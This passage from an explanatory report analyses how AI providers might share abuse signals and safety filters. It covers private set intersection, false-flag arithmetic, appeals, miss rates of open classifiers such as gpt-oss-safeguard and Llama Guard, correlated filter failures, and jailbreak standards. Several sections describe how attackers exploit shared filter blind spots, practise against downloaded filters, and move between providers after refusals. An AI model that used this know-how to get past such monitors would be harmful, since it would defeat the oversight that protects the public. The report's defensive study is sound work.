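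A supplier that follows all these rules can still miss a dangerous order if it sees only part of that order. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raises this objection in 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese news report on the policy, but he still thinks the policy will make misuse harder. Better software solves part of the problem. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four screening programs on fragments of AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. Two reliably recognised fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, and the other two improved after an upgrade.

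When pieces look harmless separately, somebody has to compare orders across suppliers. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan proposed a way for suppliers to share data on potentially malicious customers, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. Under the new policy, reports of flagged orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI, who could connect two suspicious orders from the same person. They would not receive reports of orders that no screening program had flagged.

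An open letter supporting compulsory screening, reproduced in GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, argues that stored records let investigators trace a threat afterwards, even when the individual sequences would not have raised concern. WinBuzzer's *AI Leaders From Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft Back DNA Screening* (2026) covers the AI industry's support for such rules. AI companies have good reason to support them, since someone who had a model's help with a pathogen would usually still need the DNA, and the companies would bear few of the costs.

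The policy leaves out privately funded laboratories. This creates another weakest-link problem because, as NTI points out, suppliers who serve only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want enough secrecy that a malicious customer can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through.

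By contrast, FAR.AI published a ranking of AI models' safeguards. Secrecy is more useful for DNA orders than for jailbreaks, because attackers can try jailbreaks with little effort. A failed DNA order may leave a name and delivery address with a company that reports to the FBI, which makes trial and error much riskier.

### Signals that could help AI providers

Most of the signals in these programmes have some use for language models, though none would catch a careful attacker alone.

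| Signal | Possible use by AI providers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| File hashes | Recognising known abuse images or malicious files that users upload | New files match nothing |
| Web addresses | Finding sites that resell accounts or distribute jailbreaks | Sites can move |
| Account details | Checking new customers against accounts that another provider closed | A banned user can register with new details |
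| Keywords and prompts | Detecting copied jailbreaks and criminals' slang | Users can reword them |
| Records of requests | Connecting parts of a project that a user has divided between providers | They expose legitimate customers' work |

Account details seem the most promising, because they could have alerted company B to the ransomware user if that user had registered with the same email address or payment card. Records of requests would reveal more, but they are the most intrusive and, as with customer data generally, the hardest to share under competition law.

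### Finding common entries without exchanging lists

Suppose company A wants to tell company B which of B's customers A has banned. If A sent its full list, B would learn about thousands of people who have never been its customers. Hashing the email addresses first offers only limited protection, because B can hash any address it can guess and look for the result in A's list. If the list contained phone numbers, B could hash every possible number.

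Private set intersection is a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the others. One version works like this:

1. Both companies use the same public formula to turn each email address into a number, h. Company A also chooses a secret number a, and company B chooses a secret number b.
2. B raises each customer's h to the power b and sends the results to A, which cannot work out the addresses without knowing b.
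3. A raises each result to the power a and returns them in the same order.
4. A raises each h on its own ban list to the power a, shuffles the results and sends them to B, which raises them to the power b.
5. B compares the two sets of numbers.

The order of the two powers makes no difference:

(hᵇ)ᵃ = (hᵃ)ᵇ = hᵃᵇ.

An address on both lists therefore produces the same final number. At each step the companies keep only the remainder after dividing by a very large prime, which makes it practically impossible to work backwards. With the small prime 23 and h = 4, a = 3 and b = 5, B's route gives 12 and then 3, while A's route gives 18 and then 3. B learns which of its customers A has banned and how long A's list is, while A learns only the length of B's list.

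The method finds only exact matches, so it misses a banned user who registers with a new address. It also relies on both companies to submit honest lists. B could add the addresses of people it is curious about and learn whether A had banned them, unless the companies limit or audit what each enters.

Private set intersection also cannot show whether a flag is right. If A banned someone by mistake, the method secretly passes that mistake on. It would not solve the problem of split DNA orders either. The suppliers could find the customers they share, but many ordinary laboratories buy from several companies. Somebody would have to examine the sequences together to find out whether the pieces combine into something dangerous.

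### When most flags are wrong

Suppose that five AI providers have the same 10 million users, of whom 100 are malicious. A signal catches 90 per cent of the malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others:

correct flags = 0.9 × 100 = 90

wrong flags = 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000

share of flags that are right = 90 ÷ 10,090 ≈ 0.9 per cent.

As with safety filters, most flags are wrong because attackers are rare. If all five providers automatically ban flagged users, about 10,000 innocent people lose access to all five services.

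Suppose each provider reviews every flag, and its reviewers clear 95 per cent of the innocent users and confirm 90 per cent of the malicious ones. The outcome depends heavily on whether the five reviews are independent.

| | Automatic bans | Independent reviews | Reviews that all make the same mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent users who lose all five services | 10,000 | Fewer than 1 | 500 |
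| Innocent users who lose at least one | 10,000 | About 2,260 | 500 |
| Malicious users who lose all five | 90 | About 53 | 81 |

Independent review almost eliminates the worst injustice, but about 37 of the 90 flagged attackers keep at least one account, which may be all they need. Real reviews would fall between the last two columns, because every reviewer starts from the same warning. The consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which assessed Lantern's effects on human rights before its launch, warned that signals lose context when they move between platforms and that the harm can be more severe when several companies act on the same mistake.

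Reviewing 10,090 flags at ten minutes each would occupy one full-time reviewer at each provider for about a year. BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment* found that some smaller companies may be unable to check every signal by hand. According to BSR, legal pressure could also lead companies to act on signals automatically, even though Lantern's rules require an investigation.

It is therefore better for the sender to check a flag before sharing it, as Lantern requires. If company A's reviewers are as accurate as those in the example, they would pass on 81 correct flags and 500 wrong ones, so about 14 per cent would be right. Each recipient would have 581 cases to review instead of 10,090. Recipients could also start by monitoring a flagged account more closely, which harms an innocent user much less than a ban.

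### Privacy duties and appeals

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers email addresses, payment details, and hashes that a company can link to a person. A company needs a legal basis to share such data. It must share no more than its purpose requires, tell people what kinds of recipients get their data, and delete the data when it no longer needs it. Stricter rules may apply to records of suspected crimes. Private set intersection reduces how much companies reveal, but a match is still personal data.

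The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Losing access to one chatbot might not qualify, but losing access to every leading model could, particularly for someone who needs them for work. Automatic bans across several providers would therefore carry more legal risk than a ban at one.

Lantern's rules resemble these duties. Signals must be lawful, necessary and proportionate to the suspected violation, and companies need privacy policies that tell users how they share data. Companies removed 44,210 signals in 2025, some because the time limit for keeping them had passed and others because they did not meet the conditions for sharing. When the suspected offender is a child, the sender passes the signal only to the company directly concerned. AI providers could do the same with any uncertain warning, since a mistaken warning does less harm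 when fewer companies receive it.

Appeals are a weaker part of these systems. GIFCT requires its members to accept appeals from users, and the Tech Coalition expects Lantern's members to assess them carefully. But a user appeals to the company that closed the account, which may not have made the original mistake. In Lantern, only the company that uploaded a signal can remove it. Someone who wins an appeal at company B could therefore still lose an account at company C because of the same signal from company A. A fairer system would report each successful appeal to the company that sent the signal and to every company that received it.

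Users also can't appeal effectively if they don't know why they lost an account. Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025), a summary of a discussion about such programmes, notes that affected people may receive no explanation. Providers have some reason to withhold details, because a full explanation could show an attacker what to change next time. But a provider could at least disclose that another company's warning played a part, which would reveal little about how it detects misuse.

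### Objections from civil liberties groups

Civil society organisations have criticised GIFCT for years. In CDT's *Civil society letter to Nick Rasmussen GIFCT* (2020), they objected to the database's growing use and scope, a "persistent lack of transparency", and governments sitting on GIFCT's advisory committee. They feared that governments could use that position to get lawful speech removed without going through a court.

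GIFCT responded by commissioning a human rights assessment from BSR and publishing it in full (GIFCT, 2021). It has also published yearly figures and invited outside researchers to review the database. Its main defence is that each member decides for itself what to remove. This is reasonable if members examine the matches, but totals of hashes and labels don't let outsiders verify that they do.

According to GIFCT, many of the people BSR consulted thought its database focused too much on Islamist extremism and too little on white supremacists. The original criteria covered only groups on a United Nations sanctions list for Al-Qaida and Islamic State. GIFCT responded by adding attackers' manifestos and other categories, which reduced the bias but enlarged a database that critics already considered too broad.

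Errors are also likely to affect some groups more than others. The Global Network Initiative lists Muslims, LGBTQ+ people and speakers of minority languages among those more likely to face wrongful action. BSR found a similar risk in Lantern for languages other than English, for which companies usually have fewer reviewers, and recommended that the Tech Coalition monitor it.

According to BSR, Lantern's members have promised not to accept signals directly from governments, to resist official attempts to gain access, and to disclose any such attempt within 14 days. But a government request to one member can still lead that member to send signals to others. The Cash App investigation began with a police request to Meta, which then shared signals with other companies. Few people would object to this in a case of child abuse, but it would be troubling if the police were looking for a protester.

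Participants in the Global Network Initiative's discussion did not want to abandon these programmes, and one thought the human rights risks of not sharing were probably larger than those of sharing. They worried that companies would gradually use signals for purposes with a weaker justification. AI providers would face this temptation too. A list of people who sought help with biological weapons could easily grow to include suspected model copiers, who threaten the companies' revenue, and then merely troublesome customers. Keeping a separate list for each purpose, with its own standard of evidence, would make it harder to expand a list's use unnoticed.

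## Common filter software and the risk of shared failures

Companies that run the same filter can stop the same requests without telling each other about their customers. Several suitable filters are free to download.

### Fixed categories and written policies

Meta's Llama Guard, the earlier example, is a language model that labels messages as safe or unsafe instead of answering them. *GuardReasoner* (2025), a paper on such filters, lists three versions, the first with 7 billion parameters and the next two with 8 billion. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested a fourth, with 12 billion.

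Llama Guard works mostly from categories of harm that it learned in training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the usual training method, in which people label thousands of examples according to a policy and the filter learns what the harmful ones have in common. The filter never receives the policy itself, so a company that changes its rules has to collect new examples and retrain the filter.

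In October 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight filters, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Each time the filter runs, the provider gives it a written policy and the text to check, and the filter writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. If a provider decides to allow questions about software flaws that already have a fix, it can edit one paragraph of the policy and apply the new rule the same day.

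OpenAI developed the release with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a $27 million non-profit that builds safety software for platforms that lack large companies' moderation tools, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. ROOST helped test the filters, worked with OpenAI to write a guide to drafting policies, and runs a community where users compare results.

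OpenAI's own products use an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. The public gpt-oss-safeguard filters are a separate implementation of the same approach, so a company that adopts them gets a filter related to OpenAI's but not identical to it. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* (2025) therefore slightly overstates the case when it describes gpt-oss-safeguard as "a moderation model currently used in some of the most consequential products".

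### How well the filters work

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives results for two kinds of test. In one, the model judged a text under several policies at once and scored only if it got all of them right. The other used ToxicChat, a public set of messages to a chatbot. The F1 score for this test, out of 100, combines the share of flagged messages that are harmful with the share of harmful messages that the filter flags.

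| Model | Right on every policy (%) | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, before filter training | 32.5 | 76.7 |

The first column makes the filters look worse than they are. If errors were independent, a filter that was right 92.6 per cent of the time on each of ten policies would get all ten right only 46 per cent of the time. The small filter does nearly as well as the large one, which matters to companies that cannot afford the large one.

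*GuardReasoner* gives Llama Guard 3 an F1 score of only 53.1 on ToxicChat, but the two teams tested under different conditions. Karne (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*. He set each filter to flag 1 per cent of ordinary prompts, then tested it on 344 harmful requests that Google's Gemma 4, the model behind the filter, sometimes answered. Llama Guard 3 missed 321 of them (93 per cent) and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b missed 153 (44 per cent).

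Both filters caught a larger share of the requests that Gemma 4 refused than of these difficult cases. But a filter adds nothing by blocking a request that the model would have refused anyway, so only the difficult cases matter. Karne also gave gpt-oss-safeguard a policy written for Llama Guard, and a better policy might have improved its result.

Public benchmarks can also overstate a filter's accuracy. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that Qwen3Guard-8B, another open filter, was right 85.3 per cent of the time on a full test set but only 33.8 per cent on new prompts that did not come from public datasets.

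It is also unclear how closely policy-reading filters follow the policy. *LPG* (2026) took texts that broke a rule, deleted that rule from the policy and ran the filters again. A filter that followed the policy should have changed its verdict to safe every time. A general model that reasoned before answering did so in 82 per cent of cases, but DynaGuard-8B, a specialised filter, did so in only 36 per cent. DynaGuard's verdicts apparently depended on what it had learned to classify as harmful, and not just on the policy it was given. The paper did not test gpt-oss-safeguard.

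### Cost and delay

A filter that writes out its reasoning needs more time and computing power than one that only gives a label. OpenAI says safety reasoning has taken up to 16 per cent of all the computing power for some of its launches. Screening everything with a fast classifier first reduces the computing power needed, and OpenAI sometimes lets an answer start before the check has finished.

In *RealGuard* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter filter that writes out its reasoning took 792 milliseconds per request. At that speed, a provider that receives a million messages a day would need 220 hours of processing to check each day's messages one at a time. If a fast filter that takes 57 milliseconds checked every message first and passed 5 per cent to the slower one, the two would need about 27 hours. Real systems check many messages at once, but the saving would be similar.

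The trade-off is becoming less severe. RealGuard takes 57 milliseconds because it reasons through internal calculations instead of text, and it scored slightly higher than the slower filter. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a filter with 4 billion parameters that achieved an F1 score of 90.3 on a set of policy tasks, within 0.2 points of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

### What a small provider gains

A company that hosts an open-weight model may have a few engineers and no safety team. It could not easily collect tens of thousands of labelled examples, but it can download a filter such as gpt-oss-safeguard and write a policy for it. The filter's licence allows commercial use and modification. TechInformed, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that the 20-billion-parameter version fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

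Adapting an existing filter can also take little time and hardware. *DecipherGuard* (2025) retrained Llama Guard 3 in 58 minutes on two consumer graphics cards. Preparing the data and checking for false positives would take longer, and a company still has to choose a suitable filter first. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 filters and found that some, including Llama Guard 2, wrongly blocked harmless content much more often than they missed harmful content, while others had the opposite fault.

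### Where a common filter fits badly

OpenAI's example uses for gpt-oss-safeguard include finding product reviews that look fake and posts about cheating in video games. The company trained the model without any additional data on biology or cybersecurity, and says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it on complex risks. A small provider therefore gets a good general moderator but not necessarily a good defence against someone planning a biological attack. The provider would also need an expert to write the policy that the model applies.

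Providers' policies differ as well, and filters detect violations of some rules much better than others. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested a range of filters on Instagram's rules and found an average F1 score of 0.715 (out of 1) for hate speech and 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity. A company that cares most about a poorly detected category may gain little from a filter that works well for its competitors.

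A filter will probably also make more mistakes in languages it understands less well. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but the test used general knowledge questions in a chat and did not measure filtering. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model answered 83.5 per cent of the questions correctly in German and 60.2 per cent in Yoruba.

The gpt-oss-safeguard filters read only text, so a service that accepts pictures needs another way to check them. A filter that checks answers may also work less well on answers from models it wasn't trained on. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) trained detectors on one model's answers and tested them on another's, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best score was 0.95, for two models of the same family, while one more distant pair scored 0.82. These were small models,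 so frontier models may behave differently.

An open filter also gives attackers something to practise on. Every failed attempt against a private filter passes through the provider's servers and may lead to a ban. Attackers who download an open filter can test attacks against it on their own computers as often as they like, and the provider sees only the final version. Account monitoring cannot detect this practice, but providers can make it harder by keeping their policies and thresholds secret and by adding private filters.

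### Two filters that each miss 5 per cent

Suppose that two filters each miss 5 per cent of harmful requests, and that nothing else stops an attacker. The effect of using both depends on whether they miss the same requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. If the filters miss shares p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

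p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With p₁ = p₂ = 0.05, this comes to 0.25 per cent plus 4.75 per cent times ρ. The filters fail independently if the correlation ρ is 0 and are effectively identical if it is 1.

If one provider places both filters in front of one model, a harmful request has to get past both. But if each filter protects a different provider's model, the attacker can try both providers and needs only one miss. The share of requests that at least one filter misses is the sum of the two separate shares minus the share that both miss:

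5% + 5% − (0.25% + 4.75% × ρ) = 9.75% − 4.75% × ρ.

| Correlation between misses | Two filters on one model: both miss | One filter on each of two models: at least one misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 7.4% |
| 1 (identical) | 5% | 5% |

A second, identical filter on the same model is useless because it misses the same requests as the first. Across two providers, however, identical filters help the defenders, because a request blocked at company A would also be blocked at company B, whereas an independent filter there might let it through. The difference grows with the number of providers. If each filter misses 5 per cent of requests, 22.6 per cent would get past at least one of five independent filters (1 − 0.95⁵), compared with only 5 per cent for five identical filters.

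The drawback of identical filters is that a harmful request missed at one company is also missed at the other. With identical filters, 5 per cent of harmful requests get through at both companies, compared with 0.25 per cent if the filters are independent. An attacker who finds one of these requests can continue at company B after company A closes the account. Independent filters also give the companies a better chance of detecting what they missed. Company B's filter would block 95 per cent of the requests that got past company A's, so company B could warn company A about an attacker who tried both. If the filters are identical, neither company receives that warning.

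A common filter helps most when it replaces a bad one. Suppose that company A's filter misses 5 per cent of harmful requests and company B's misses 30 per cent. If they fail independently, an attacker who tries both gets 33.5 per cent of requests past at least one filter. If company B adopts company A's filter, the figure falls to 5 per cent. But a provider that gave up a stronger filter for a weaker common one would make its service less safe.

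Companies could also run the common filter alongside their own. If each filter independently misses 5 per cent of harmful requests, such a request would get through at company A or company B only 0.49 per cent of the time, because it would have to pass the common filter and at least one of the private ones. But using two filters also blocks more harmless requests. If each wrongly blocks 1 per cent, a customer would have nearly 2 per cent of theirs blocked.

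### How independent real filters are

Combining filters has worked less well in practice than these calculations predict. Karne compared seven filters in pairs, including Llama Guard 3 and gpt-oss-safeguard, and found that 15 of the 21 pairs missed the same requests more often than independent filters would. Adding a second filter reduced misses but increased false positives. When he held each pair to the same 1 per cent false-positive limit as a single filter, blocking whatever either one flagged never did better than the best single filter.

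Alotaibi and Ahmed studied a stack of seven safeguards and also found that their failures overlapped. Much of the overlap arose because some harmful tasks were easier than others to get out of the model, whichever safeguards were in place. Combining filters that look very different may therefore bring less independence than a company expects. Calculations from the separate safeguards also underestimated how often the full stack would wrongly refuse harmless requests. The predicted refusal rate for a deliberately difficult set was 60 per cent, but the actual rate was 83 per cent.

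Filters that companies build separately may become more alike over time, because many are language models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) studied 20 open-weight models and found that safeguard failures carry over more readily between similar models.

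If companies' separate filters already share many blind spots, the companies lose less diversity by adopting a common one. They also gain less, because an attacker who moves between companies already has fewer new chances to get through than if the filters failed independently.

### Monoculture

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, by analogy with farms that all plant the same crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that employers screening job applicants can make worse decisions as a group when they all adopt one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the method any of them used before and no unexpected shock occurs.

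The result applies only partly to safety filters. A bad hiring choice mostly harms the employer, but a dangerous answer from any one provider can harm the public, so defenders have a reason to want every provider to refuse the same dangerous requests. The comparison with hiring works better for harmless users, who suffer when every provider wrongly refuses the same request.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and Kumar, 2022) uses the term "outcome homogenization" for cases where the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker. Suppose two companies' filters each wrongly block 1 per cent of the same million harmless cybersecurity requests. Both would block about 100 of the same requests if their errors were independent, but 10,000 if the filters were identical. A security engineer whose work triggered the shared filter would have no other provider to turn to, even though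 no company had blacklisted the engineer.

Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike. The results for sharing a base model were mixed and depended on how each user adapted it. Companies might therefore keep some diversity by retraining a common filter on their own data, but Nvidia's Aegis Guard, a retrained version of Llama Guard, still behaves much like the original, according to *ThinkGuard* (2025). Giving the filter a different policy at each company could also help, though not if the filter judges by what it learned in training instead, as DynaGuard seems to.

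Some philosophers think the worry is exaggerated. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that monoculture makes it more likely that the same people lose out everywhere, and argues that it can both increase and reduce people's control over their prospects. Separate filters with the same bias would exclude the same people anyway. For safety filters, this objection is stronger the more existing filters overlap, and Karne's results suggest that the overlap is considerable but far from complete.

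A common filter is also easier to repair. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on the kind of request it had been missing, and the share it caught rose from 24 to 89 per cent. Companies could use jailbreaks shared through the Frontier Model Forum in the same way, and one repair would serve every company that installed the new version. Repairs can also spread new mistakes. The retrained filter flagged 9.4 per cent of a set of harmless prompts containing alarming words, up from 0.4 per cent.

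### Experiments in joint filtering

No rival providers appear to have published an experiment with a common filter, or with coordinated separate filters, on their live services. The two closest experiments are one within a single company and one in simulation. FAR.AI could partly fill this gap by repeating its July test with the same open filter in front of all four models. The number of jailbreaks that then beat every model would show how much protection the companies had lost through shared failure.

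*BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025) describes how Microsoft's separate AI services could warn each other about attacks when privacy rules stop them from sharing users' prompts. The system removes personal details from a suspicious prompt and converts the rest into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then keeps only the sign of each number, as a 1 or a 0, and flips some of these digits at random, about 12 per cent at the main privacy setting. Another service can compare the resulting fingerprint with those of its own past prompts.

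The system recognised reworded attacks with an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.77 for an older kind of fingerprint. In a collection of 100,000 prompts, it ranked the correct match first 79.2 per cent of the time, compared with 85.3 per cent without the privacy protection.

This is better than ordinary prompt fingerprints could achieve, but the test was fairly easy. A language model wrote the reworded attacks, all in English, and the harmless examples were pairs of unrelated prompts, whereas attackers and defenders often make similar requests. Gill and colleagues also did not test whether someone could reconstruct a prompt from its fingerprint, which rival companies would want to know before exchanging fingerprints.

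*Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests a way for several operators to train one filter without pooling their data. The filter, FGLGuard, monitors teams of AI agents that message each other. Each operator trains a copy on its own records and sends only the changes in the filter's parameters to a central server. The server averages the changes and returns an updated filter, and the process repeats.

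In one experiment, four simulated operators each had a different kind of data. The table uses the same scale as before, where 0.5 is chance.

| Operator's data | Trained jointly, data kept private | Trained on pooled data |
|---|---|---|
| Planted attacks on software tools | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 0.673 | 0.662 |
| R-Judge | 0.797 | 0.798 |
| AgentDojo | 0.589 | 0.619 |

Keeping the data private barely reduced performance, while a filter trained only on another operator's data did much worse, with average scores between 0.537 and 0.573. This is good evidence that operators can learn from attacks on each other's systems without seeing each other's records. But the joint filter was only slightly better than chance on AgentDojo.

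In a live test, FGLGuard cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo's agents from 40 to 23 per cent. Yu and colleagues had trained that version only on AgentDojo data, divided among several simulated operators, so the result does not show what four different companies would achieve. On Agent-SafetyBench, the score of a filter trained for that benchmark fell from 0.726 to 0.637 when they ran the agents on Qwen3-8B instead of GPT-5 nano. Rival providers run models that differ at least as much as these two. An operator in a real federation could also send false updates to weaken everyone's filter, and the simulation did not include this kind of attack.

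## Proposals for minimum safeguards and customer checks at every provider

A company with weak safeguards can stay out of the Frontier Model Forum, ignore a warning about a jailbreak or choose not to install a free filter. Two proposals from 2026 would give such companies less choice. FAR.AI has defined a level of jailbreak resistance that every leading model should reach. Microsoft wants governments to test the most advanced models before release and providers to check who gets access to dangerous capabilities.

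### What the Minimal Standard requires

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards in July 2026 alongside its comparison of four models. The standard covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Timm and colleagues define it as requiring "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards" that prevent any known or easily discovered jailbreak of the listed kinds from reliably getting usable help from the model. They recommend several defences, including independent filters and monitors that read the model's reasoning, but a developer can achieve the required resistance in other ways.

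FAR.AI checks models with the test behind its leaderboard. A jailbreak that worked on 50 of a domain's 72 requests would not count as universal, though an attacker would find it very useful. FAR.AI also tries only 1,500 of the more than 100 million possible combinations of known techniques. It therefore treats the standard as a minimum, since a model that passes may still be insecure. A model that fails is open to attacks that its competitors already block.

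The standard sets no limit on false positives, so a government that adopted it would need to add a test using harmless requests, like the one in Artificial Analysis' Safety Index.

### Why it uses only existing defences

It is hard to decide how strong safeguards should be. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research institute GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, compare them across models or decide how to strengthen them as models become more capable. FAR.AI avoids most of this problem by asking for defences that several leading developers already use in their products and have publicly described, so a developer that fails cannot easily argue that the standard is impossible to meet.

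The drawback is that current practice sets the standard's level, regardless of the danger. If every company had poor defences against some kind of attack, the standard would not require better ones. It also would not rise when models became more dangerous, unless FAR.AI revised it.

The standard has no legal force, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems, use it to decide which models to test most closely, or refer to it in international agreements. For example, a health ministry could refuse to buy a chatbot until its developer met the standard. Such a requirement would put pressure on companies that want public contracts, but very little on those that sell only to consumers.

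### Government testing before release

Microsoft's white paper *AI Safety Can't Wait* (8 December 2026) would give governments a much larger role. Developers would have to submit models at the "true frontier" to government testing before release, in addition to their own tests and independent ones. Governments would set standards for safety and robustness. They could respond to a bad result in stages, from requesting more information or stronger safeguards to restricting a company's computing power.

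Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also wants the US government to be able to halt a release. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026), he compared the agency he has in mind to the Food and Drug Administration, which vets drugs before companies can sell them.

The two proposals could work together, since a government could use FAR.AI's standard as part of its test, but they differ in which models they cover. *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft would exempt open-weight models from government testing to spare smaller developers rules they cannot meet. A model six months behind the frontier might also escape testing, even though it could do what the most dangerous models did six months earlier.

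Microsoft says governments and companies should use the time before a capability spreads to strengthen the systems it could be used to attack. That is sensible, but it does not improve the safeguards of models that later gain the same capability. Testing only frontier models could therefore leave the weakest provider's safeguards no stronger.

### Who would have to prove their identity

Microsoft also proposes "know your customer" checks, which would catch some of the people whom model testing misses. Banks already use such checks against money laundering. A provider would have to identify anyone who obtains very large amounts of computing power or special access to high-risk capabilities, find out who ultimately controls that access, and watch for signs of misuse. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait* reports that the checks would cover intermediaries and continue after a customer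 gained access.

These examples show how the checks might work.

| Customer | Who would check | What they would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who uses a chatbot to write letters | Probably nobody | The use carries little risk |
| A security researcher who wants a model with fewer cyber restrictions | The model's provider | The researcher's identity and employer, and later signs of misuse |
| A company that rents enough processors to train a frontier model | The cloud provider | The company's owners and what it does with the processors |
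| A business that resells access to a powerful model | The provider that supplies it | Who the real users are |

Checks on resellers could hinder the proxy services that Anthropic accused of running thousands of fraudulent accounts. Verified identities would also make shared warnings more useful, because a banned user could not return just by registering a new email address. Some banned users would still use stolen documents or pay someone else to apply.

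Open-weight models are harder to cover. The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) reports Smith's view that checks at cloud providers could add a layer of protection for these models. Whether the checks would catch an attacker depends on how much computing power triggers them. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo would fit on 14 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, far fewer than a company needs to train a frontier model. A rule aimed at frontier-scale computing would miss an attacker who rented those 14 processors, and lowering the threshold enough to catch the attacker would also subject many universities and small businesses to checks.

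### What the law requires in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise safeguards that are sufficiently robust against jailbreaks and similar attacks, but the code sets no measurable level of robustness. Each company defines in its own framework which risks it considers acceptable. The code lists restricting access to vetted users as one possible safeguard but does not require it.

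California's SB 53 also lets large developers write their own safety frameworks, which they must publish and follow or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A jailbreak that a tester finds and nobody misuses would not normally count as such an incident.

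Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that new laws increasingly build companies' safety frameworks into reporting requirements, so a company with a weak framework may be held only to weak commitments. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a sample framework based mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53. It warned that the sample might not fully comply with either, and said it did not believe the sample reduced risks to acceptable levels. A framework that follows the general shape of the rules may therefore still lack strong safeguards.

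US federal practice is mostly voluntary. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let the US and British testing institutes examine their models before release. In September 2026, executives from six leading AI companies accepted voluntary safety standards that President Donald Trump called "morally binding", according to BNN Bloomberg. The government has also informally pressed companies to delay releases, and used export controls to force Claude Fable 5 offline. *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Smith calling this approach "regulation without transparent or complete rules".

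| Rule or proposal | Legal force | Required resistance to jailbreaks | Customer checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's Minimal Standard | None | No easily found universal jailbreak of the listed kinds | None |
| Microsoft's proposal | None | Governments would decide | Required for high-risk access |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but supports a binding law | "Sufficiently robust", with no measured level | Optional |
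| California's SB 53 | Binding on large developers | Whatever the developer's framework promises | Not required |
| US federal practice | Mostly voluntary | No published level | No general requirement |

No existing rule requires one provider to warn another about a jailbreak or a dangerous customer. Companies report incidents to public authorities, which may or may not pass the information on.

Microsoft's plan would go a little further. It separates the compulsory reporting of critical incidents from the "protected sharing" of vulnerabilities, near misses and warning signals. Legal protection could ease companies' worries about competition law and make it safer for one company to tell another about a banned customer, but it would not require them to share anything.

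### A refused customer who leaves the scheme

Suppose both proposals become law where companies A and B operate. Company A refuses to help the user who wants ransomware for an attack on a hospital, and closes the user's account. The user then opens an ordinary account with company B, which doesn't ask for identification because ordinary use carries little risk.

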